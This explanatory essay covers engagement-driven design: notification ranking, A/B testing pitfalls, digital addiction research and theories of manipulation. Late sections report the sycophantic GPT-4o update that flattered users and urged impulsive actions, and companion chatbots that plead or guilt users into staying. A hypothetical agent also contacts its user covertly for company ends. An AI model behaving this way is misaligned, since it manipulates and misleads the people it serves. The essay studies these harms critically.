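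Instagram's filter for its daily digest didn't account for this difference. It dropped notifications that users were unlikely to click, and Meta (2022) reported that this raised the click rate significantly. But many of the digests went to active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. Clicks measured how much people liked the notification, but the company needed to know what effect it had. To estimate p₀, the company has to withhold notifications from some people at random and see who comes back anyway.

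Other companies published versions of this calculation in 2018. *Near Real-time Optimization of Activity-based Notifications* (Gao, Gupta and colleagues) describes how LinkedIn balanced extra engagement against the number of notifications it sent. *Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest* (Zhao, Narita and colleagues) describes how Pinterest treated the number of messages each user received as a budget to distribute, and accounted for the long-term loss from people unsubscribing.

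Duolingo, the language-learning app, already sent daily reminders and wanted to choose their wording. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes a system that learns which wording brings people back. The system lowers the score of any message a user has seen recently and lets the score recover over time, because a joke works less well the second day in a row. It therefore accounts for fatigue, which the models of spreading activity left out.

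Current systems keep the same logic and use more predictions. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025) describes two separate decisions: whether to show a notification inside Facebook and whether to push it to the user's phone. The system's predictions include whether the user will click, open the app or react to the content, and whether the notification will lead them to turn off push notifications. Its inputs include how long the user has been away and how many notifications of the same type they have clicked. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) proposes penalising each new notification more heavily as a user receives more of them, especially if they are similar or arrive close together.

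Platforms can also use notifications to get people to post. *Facebook Increased Visibility* (2023) is one user's account of being told that his posts would get extra reach. Every week or so, Facebook messaged him that the extra reach would continue if he kept posting things that interested people. In late March, it said that engagement had slowed. He had mostly ignored the offer because his posting habits were already settled, and he found it hard to tell whether it had done anything. One person's experience can't show how well the offer worked in general, but it does show that a prompt doesn't always change a habit.

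### Most changes do little

Duolingo's new system raised daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%, compared with a strong earlier method. These are good results for a company. Cheng and colleagues found that a redesigned sharing interface increased views from sharing by about half a percent, even counting every round of resharing.

Many changes fail to achieve their aim. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), who ran experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they targeted. In products that engineers had already refined for years, such as Bing and Google search, the share was nearer 10% to 20%. Companies also have more reason to publish their successes than their failures, so published results probably overstate what a typical change can do.

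A small average effect can still matter to a very large company. Half a percent of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users is 18 million people. A small average can also hide large differences between users, since a feature that leaves most people unaffected may keep a few others up at night.

### When the long run reverses the short run

Facebook once sent a test group only a few notifications, and use of the site fell. The company's data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so they kept the test going for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a first-person account of the test. Ending the test after a few weeks would have led to the opposite conclusion.

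The data scientists' explanation was that people who were interrupted less came back more on their own. The sending rule suggests another possible reason, which is that people who receive few notifications have less cause to switch them off, so the remaining ones keep getting through. The account gives the direction and timing of the change, which is enough to show that a short test can get the direction of an effect wrong, but not to estimate how much another company would gain by sending fewer notifications.

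Fewer notifications are not always better. In the LinkedIn test described earlier, one or two early push notifications made new members more engaged on average. The first message of the week can remind someone that a service exists, but Facebook was starting from a much higher volume, and a twentieth message mostly interrupts her.

A short test can also understate an effect that takes time to appear. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment that varied how many advertisements nearly 35 million users of Pandora, an internet radio service, heard between songs, and kept each listener in the same group for 21 months. People who heard more advertisements listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. Listeners drifted away over many months, perhaps as they noticed that the service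 had become less pleasant.

Both experiments concern annoyances, which people may take a long time to act on. The effect of a novelty often fades, because users try a new button out of curiosity and use it less once they have seen what it does. A company that tests features for two weeks at a time will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of novelties and underestimate that of annoyances.

### Taking the ranking away

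The largest published effects come from removing a central feature. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 United States election. From late September to late December, the researchers replaced the usual ranked feed with a newest-first feed for a random group of consenting users. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, including those who kept the ranked feed.

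People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the group with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about 21%. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, a reduction of about 11%. The volunteers were therefore unusually heavy users, and lighter users might have reacted less, or left the platforms.

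How much of this to attribute to ranking depends on the feed it is compared with. A strictly chronological feed is a crude replacement, because a few accounts that post constantly can fill it. The experiment shows how much time Meta's ranking added relative to that feed, but switching to a well-designed feed with a different goal might reduce time spent by less.

Some of the lost time also went to other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who lost the ranked feed on Facebook spent more time on Instagram, which Meta also owns, so Meta kept some of that time. Those who lost it on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. When people switch apps like this, measuring use of only one app overstates the change in their total screen time. If regulators required every platform to make the same change at once, people would have fewer alternatives, and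 the effect on total use could be larger than the experiment suggests.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X without the company's help. In 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Because X offers both, some participants switched feeds and others stayed with the one they already used. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement.

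The ranked feed also led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after going back to the chronological feed. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, the earlier ranking still partly influenced what they saw. Turning a feature off for a few weeks therefore doesn't show how people would have behaved if they had never had it. The same applies to the Meta experiment, whose participants had built up their lists of friends and accounts over years of ranked feeds.

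### Autoplay

With autoplay off, a Netflix viewer has to decide to start the next episode. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) studied how this affected 76 users in the United States. Participants watched significantly less per day and had significantly shorter sessions when autoplay was off.

Netflix is a useful comparison with social media because its subscribers pay a monthly fee, so an extra episode doesn't automatically bring in more money. The autoplay study also changed only one feature, whereas a chronological feed changes everything a user sees. But 76 participants are too few for a precise estimate, and they knew whether autoplay was on. Some may have watched less because the study made them think about their viewing. Netflix could run the same test on millions of subscribers without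 drawing their attention to it, and could follow them long enough to see whether they got used to pressing a button to start the next episode.

### When the comparison group is affected too

An experiment on a social network usually affects its comparison group too, as the LinkedIn anniversary messages showed. In *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) studied this spillover through a large experiment on Facebook. They randomly encouraged some users to respond to their friends' posts, then measured what the friends did.

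People who received more feedback went on to post more and give others more feedback. The effects were substantial, and they reached people whose own version of Facebook had not changed. Estimates of the same effects from ordinary records of who had received feedback were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no single correction would have fixed them.

A standard A/B test can underestimate the effect of a prompt when that effect spills over to unprompted users. Suppose a platform prompts half its users, and each of them writes ten extra posts. Each post draws an average of 0.4 replies, split equally between the two halves. Counting replies, prompted users average 12 extra actions and the others average 2, so the measured effect is 10. If the platform prompts everyone, there are twice as many extra posts to answer, and each user averages 14 extra actions. The test therefore leaves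 out more than a quarter of the effect, even without counting replies to replies.

When people compete for a fixed amount of attention, the test overstates the effect instead. Suppose the platform moves the posts of half its creators higher in every feed. Each of them gains ten views and each of the others loses ten, so the test shows a gain of 20 views per creator. If the platform then gives every creator the same boost, nobody moves up and the gain disappears. Platforms can reduce both errors by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same test group, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare, which makes it harder to detect the half-percent effects that most changes produce.

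## Does heavy use show what people want?

Companies that aim for engagement can defend it with an idea from economics called revealed preference, which treats what people choose as the best evidence of what they want. The defence has three premises:

1. People choose what they use.
2. Their choices reveal their preferences.
3. Giving people what they prefer benefits them.

If all three are true, a change that makes people watch more also makes them better off. The company wouldn't need good intentions, because pursuing advertising revenue would lead it to serve its users. The defence is partly common sense. Adults can close an app whenever they like, and a platform that ignored their behaviour and guessed at their deeper wishes would often guess wrong.

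### Choice and habit

Adults can open Instagram without much thought, even though nobody forces them to. One way to test this is to see whether their use today depends on how much they used the app a few weeks ago. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such a test, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time.

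Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and stayed lower after the payments stopped. The group spent 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Some of each week's use therefore comes from habits formed in earlier weeks. If a platform's notifications raise use in March, part of the extra use in April will be habit. If the platform treats April's use as a new choice, it is partly measuring the effect of its own notifications.

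Participants predicted this after-effect accurately but barely acted on it. They knew three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, so cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier. They did cut down early, but only by about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes the habit fully into account. So people choose their use with a fair idea of what will follow, but they give little weight to how today's use will affect next month's.

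### Two selves sharing one account

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may love chips, or she may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms are in the position of the host, who must decide whether to refill it. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which weighs the visit against other uses of the time. They measure the user's welfare by the reflective self's benefit alone. The platform's sole aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

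Suppose each video is worth v points to the reflective self while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W points elsewhere. After each video, the chance that she is still interested is q. The chance that the impulsive self starts another video regardless is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Once her interest has run out, she keeps watching for as long as the impulse lasts, losing W points on each video. On average,

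Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from five videos to six, but one raises the user's benefit and the other lowers it. An A/B test that records only session length would show the same result for both. In the last row, a visit would leave the user four points worse off, so she stays away. If the platform can adjust only p, sessions are longest when p is about 0.83, where she watches ten videos and gains nothing. The company would see engagement climb steadily until its heaviest users suddenly quit.

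Moreishness isn't always bad. If raising p to 0.5 also made each video worth 2.4 points instead of 2, the user's benefit would rise to 6, because the better videos would more than make up for the wasted time. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that engagement isn't a reliable guide, but also that content with impulsive appeal isn't always harmful. A platform has to find out which kind of content it has, and it can't do that from viewing time alone.

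The model favors platforms by assuming that the reflective self knows what an average visit is worth and stays away if that value is negative. Under this assumption, anyone who keeps coming back must be gaining something. This requires people to foresee their own lapses. In the 2020 experiment, the comparison group underestimated its future use by about 4%, so the assumption is not far off for adults. The model also assumes that people who stay away lose nothing except the videos they would have watched, which is much less safe to assume when all of a user's friends are on the site.

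### Limits people set on themselves

If people used their apps as much as they wanted, they would have no reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues tested this by giving a randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override a limit. The researchers encouraged people to set limits but offered no reward. Even so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits in place through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants valued three weeks' use of the feature at $4.20 on average.

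The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes less per day, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than double the effect of the limits because, in the model, overuse today builds a habit that raises use later. The 48-minute estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade, whereas the 22-minute effect of the limits was measured directly.

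People also vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. Participants volunteered through social media advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably led more people to use the feature than a menu option would have. The experiment also predates much of the growth in short videos.

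By this estimate, people would choose about two-thirds of their use in advance, which counts against critics who say that use doesn't reflect what people want. But a company that treats every minute as equally wanted will be wrong about nearly a third of them, and most wrong about the people who have the most trouble stopping.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they want what a feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets mixed in random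 order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Readers rated the engagement-ranked tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of answers, and a shift of 0.06 would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed contained considerably more anger, and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side.

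Twitter's internal tests found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so much of the extra time came with little or no increase in how much people said they valued the tweets. The gap was widest for politics, where people may respond to a post because it infuriates them. The study covers one platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also compares the ranked feed only with a chronological one, so the ranked feed's small advantage doesn't rule out a much better design.

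### Habit, self-control and addiction

People often use the word "addiction" for habits, self-control problems and clinical addiction, which are different conditions. In a habit, past use makes present use more likely, which can be harmless or even useful, as with practising the piano every evening. People with a self-control problem use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Clinical addiction is a cluster of symptoms, which Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. The main American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no diagnosis for social media.

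Economists use "addiction" to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem, so Allcott and colleagues can speak of digital addiction without diagnosing anyone. The 31% they report is a share of time spent on apps, not a share of people who are ill.

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think that calling heavy use an "addiction" does harm. In their survey of Instagram users, 18% felt somewhat addicted and 5% substantially so, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of clinical addiction, according to NDTV's *New study shows most Instagram use is habit, not addiction*. The sample had only about 380 people, so 2% is roughly eight, too few for a precise estimate. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson adds that the true rate is probably lower, because a professional would not diagnose everyone in the at-risk group. In a follow-up with 824 users, people asked to think of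 their scrolling as an addiction felt less in control and blamed themselves more than people told it was a habit.

Other surveys appear to show much more addiction because they count single symptoms, which are far more common than the whole cluster. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one behaviour from a list of more severe signs, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut back. Calling most heavy users addicts overstates their problem, but losing an hour of sleep every night is a real problem even if a doctor would not diagnose addiction.

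The word can also describe a feature rather than a person, as in the legal term "addictive design". Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature raise engagement, and researchers have so far done little to tell them apart.

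### Does giving people what they want help them?

People can get exactly what they prefer and still be worse off. The strongest claims of this kind concern teenagers. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) combines surveys, company documents, experiments and long-term studies to argue that ordinary use is unsafe. It cites an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28% said they had witnessed bullying on the platform. Nobody could plausibly count these experiences as preferences that the service had satisfied.

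The effect on mood is harder to establish. In the 2020 experiment, paying adults to use their apps less raised a measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In an earlier experiment, four weeks without Facebook had an effect of the same size. Allcott and colleagues put the gain at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes a dispute over whether effects of this size are trivial, as many scholars would say, or could add up to a great deal of harm across millions of young people.

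Sceptics also point to evidence from whole populations. Outside the countries where young people's wellbeing has dropped, their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally widespread, as *happiness and social media* (2026) notes. In a sample of 47 countries, the difference between a low and a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a change in life satisfaction six times as large as the change associated with the difference between high and low social media use, according to CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). These comparisons count against the idea that social media alone explains the decline, though they can't establish causation, since a teenager may spend more time online because she feels she doesn't belong.

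Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which side is more likely to be right, as a jury would in a civil case, because they think delaying accounts until 16 would do little harm. They acknowledge that 74% of American teenagers feel more connected to their friends' lives through social media, and that 52% feel more accepted or supported, but consider these benefits irrelevant to whether the product is safe. The benefits do matter to whether teenagers gain from getting what they want. There is strong evidence that some teenagers suffer serious harm, but the average effect of several hours of use a day over several years remains uncertain, because the experiments last weeks and mostly involve adults.

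### When people would pay for everyone to leave

Even a user with perfect self-control can be worse off because a service exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw an amount at random and make a real offer of it only to students who had asked for that much or less.

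The researchers then asked the same question, but with other students at the university also being asked to leave. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to have every participating student, including the person answering, leave at once. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average answers from current users.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
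|---|---|---|
| Only she leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Other students are also asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok and Instagram users who would leave only if paid would, on average, pay to have everyone leave together. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on having the app on campus, as did 46% of Instagram users. Students who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more. Users who wished the apps didn't exist most often said they kept using them for fear of missing out. Only 5% of all respondents wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison.

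For example, suppose an app is worth 0 points to a student if nobody uses it. If all her friends use it, joining them is worth −1 because it wastes her time, and staying off is worth −3 because she misses their plans. She joins, and would need 2 points in compensation to leave alone, but she would give up as much as 1 point to have everyone leave. Her choice to join shows only that she prefers using the app to being left out.

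An ordinary A/B test can't show whether a user would prefer that everyone used the service less, because nearly everyone else stays on it whichever group she is in. When a platform gets many people to post more, those who stay away also miss more. Some of them then come back, and the platform records their return as demand. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this gives a company a perverse incentive, because it can gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. They suggest that notifications may steer people towards whatever they would most fear missing. Self-control problems can spread in a similar way, since one person's overuse gives her friends a reason to be online too.

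The evidence comes from one experiment on students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated, and WellBeing International notes that nobody has replicated it. The answers also varied with the question, since 60% of TikTok users would pay for a month without it on campus but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the 60% may have just liked the idea of a shared break. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective time away from social media, so they have a stake in the idea. Even so, given the experiment's results, the burden of proof falls on those who infer from a service's popularity that its users are glad it exists.

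### What people say can mislead too

Defenders of engagement can reply that asking people what they want is no more reliable than watching what they do. People may describe who they would like to be and request documentaries they will never watch. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. That gap may mean they regard the time as wasted, but it also means there is no single figure for what the service is worth to them.

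A feed built from stated preferences can also have faults. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger. They were also less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without removing the other side's tweets.

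In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. Brown argues that engagement-based feeds frustrate the wants people endorse on reflection, because clicks are weak evidence of them. But some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them, and recommendations can also help people find out who they are by suggesting things they had never considered. The late-night viewers on the Chinese video platform who discovered a taste for celebrity videos might be an example, although they discovered it at three in the morning and might not endorse it on reflection.

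OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, showed the limits of relying on quick approval. Companies train such models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

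Some expert testers felt that OpenAI's updated GPT-4o model was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it on that evidence. The company began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to make the model sycophantic, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

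The problem in this episode was the timing of the ratings, not the inferring of wishes from behaviour, since a thumbs-up is a stated preference. Users rated each answer immediately, before they could know whether the advice was good. Asking them a week later whether a conversation had helped would have produced fewer but more useful responses.

### Regret and paternalism

In a survey by Haidt and Rausch with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never been invented, and 50% said the same of X. People can wish this of something that has, on balance, done them good, so their regret doesn't prove harm. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more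 than $300 billion a year. A user may therefore overuse an app and still be better off having it. However, if the benefit estimates are based on what people would need to be paid to leave a platform while others stay, they count relief from the fear of missing out as a benefit, even when the platform created that fear.

The remaining objection is that acting on people's reflective wishes, against their behaviour, is paternalistic. This objection is strongest when someone else decides what those wishes are. It doesn't apply to the limits in the 2020 experiment, because participants set their own and 42% had told the researchers they didn't want to change. Nor can a platform avoid the issue by relying on engagement, because choosing which responses to reward already favours some of a user's wishes over others.

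Collective traps are harder to deal with, because no user can make everyone else leave. A ban would take the service away from everyone, including people who value it. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense, partly for this reason. In their sample, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users didn't put a negative value on having the app around.

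## When does steering become manipulation?

A false alert telling a user that someone has mentioned her may lead her to a conversation she enjoys. Most people would still object to how it got her there. People usually call this manipulation, and the meaning of the term also matters in law because European Union rules ban some manipulative interfaces.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, which is also true of good advice. Most theories place manipulation between persuasion, which offers someone reasons and leaves the choice to her, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option, as a threat does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups,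 which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The target is unaware of the influence, or can't easily become aware of it because it undermines assumptions she can normally rely on. The manipulator must intend to hide it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as insecurity or a bias in reasoning, which is more worrying when they target one person's particular weaknesses. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation.

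They illustrate the idea with someone who loves martinis but thinks she shouldn't drink. If her friends put martinis in front of her, they tempt her openly, and she can weigh what they are doing and resist. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will see them, they manipulate her, even though she makes a better decision as a result.

A guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Her father hid nothing, yet many people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that if Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This saves the definition,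 but it puts guilt trips that people can resist in the same class as weak arguments.

### Careless influence

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. In Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

- She aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons he has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

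Janice's father meets both conditions if he would have used guilt whether or not it helped her see a reason to stay at home. A salesman also meets them if he appeals to a buyer's pride without caring whether this helps the buyer learn anything useful about the car.

Under this definition, a host who plays lively music to get her guests dancing manipulates them, unless she cares whether the music shows them a reason to dance. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, and holds that calling an act "manipulative" leaves open whether it is wrong. People who use the word as an accusation will find the definition too broad.

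Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick doesn't count as manipulation when the customer sees through it. Regulators might then conclude that users should learn to spot tricks, rather than that companies should stop using them. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing successful manipulation from "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick can be a manipulative practice even if it fails.

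### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, Noggle proposed that people have ideals for their beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulation on this account is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) defends a theory called the Mistake Account.

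The trickery account handles guilt trips well, because Janice's father may be making her feel guiltier than he thinks the trip deserves. But if he sincerely believes she ought to feel that guilty, he is not tricking her. In the martini examples, the account implies that friends who tempt someone to want a drink she has reason to refuse are manipulating her, because they move her away from the ideal, and that friends who secretly post true articles are not, because they move her towards it. Susser and colleagues reach the opposite verdict in both cases.

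Another approach treats manipulation as pressure, short of coercion, to do what the influencer wants. It fits nagging and emotional blackmail, which are obvious and need not involve any mistake by the target. But it leaves out quiet methods that apply no pressure, as when a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate because patients then agree more often.

### Nudges and hypernudges

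The surgeon's choice of words is a *nudge*. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for any way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, and so does a platform that turns autoplay on by default.

The definition of a nudge does not mention awareness, reasons or mistakes, so a nudge may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are acceptable because they are transparent and help people choose. Sunstein separately defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues point out that deciding what is sufficient already requires a judgment about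 how people ought to treat each other.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined *hypernudge* for nudging that uses large amounts of data and continually adapts. Unlike a cafeteria, which arranges its shelves once for everyone, a feed can change what it shows each person on every visit, based on what they chose before. Susser and colleagues regard hypernudges as hidden and aimed at individual weaknesses, which would make them manipulative by definition. But a feed can adapt openly and use a person's data to help them find, for example, a recipe.

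### Seven cases

The table applies the accounts of manipulation to seven ways of getting someone to use a service. The reminder shows its sender and purpose and includes a link to switch it off. The personal AI agent handles its user's diary and messages, and in this example it contacts her without being asked.

| Case | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
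| True message alert | No | Only if the sender ignores whether it shows a reason to look | No | No |
| False "someone mentioned you" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| True alert timed for when the user is lonely | Yes, if the timing is concealed | Yes, if the sender cares only that it works | Yes, if meant to make the message seem more important than it is | Slight |
| Streak counter | No | Yes, if the designer cares only that it works | Yes, if meant to make the count seem more important than it is | Yes |
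| Openly labelled reminder | No | Only if the sender ignores whether it shows a reason to return | No | Only if it nags |
| Chatbot that pleads at goodbye | Depends on what the user believes | Yes, if the designer cares only that it works | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that makes contact unprompted | Yes, if it conceals whose aims it serves | Depends on how the company chooses its messages | Depends on the message | Depends on the message |

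The false mention is the only case that counts as manipulation on three of the accounts without further conditions. The true alert shows the main weakness of the careless-influence account. On that account, a true alert is manipulative if the company would send anything that got people to tap, even though the alert states exactly why the user might want to look. The same alert would not be manipulative if it came from a company that cared whether there was something worth reading.

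Susser and colleagues discuss a tactic similar to the streak counter. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were $10 away from earning $330. The figure was arbitrary and exploited people's attachment to goals, but Susser and colleagues judged the messages not manipulative because drivers could see what Uber was doing and the messages weren't closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages for when a driver had bills to pay. An alert timed for when a user is lonely works the same way, because the user sees a true message but not why it arrived at that moment.

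The personal agent is harder to judge because its user has good reason to assume that it works for her. If it tells her that her flight has moved, no account counts this as manipulation, provided that whoever designed the agent cared whether she had a reason to know. But if the company has set the agent to increase use, it might suggest a chat on a quiet Sunday evening. She can see the suggestion, but its purpose undermines her usual assumption that the agent works for her. This counts as hidden influence if the company intends to conceal that purpose. The agent also has access to her diary and correspondence, so it can target her far more precisely than an ordinary notification could.

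### What happens when a chatbot pleads

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to change their minds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records. In some groups of long conversations, more than half included one.

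The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an AI companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six popular apps. The share they classed as manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellness and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, but one app can't show that this explains the difference. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies expressed hurt, hinted at something the user would miss or described grabbing the user by the arm.

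In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea not to leave because she needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A refusal to let the user go, with a grab of the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
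| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but from a baseline of less than one message for every four people. The hint also invited a reply, while the neutral goodbye gave participants nothing to answer, so some of the increase may come from ordinary politeness. A friendly question about the user's evening would have been a useful comparison.

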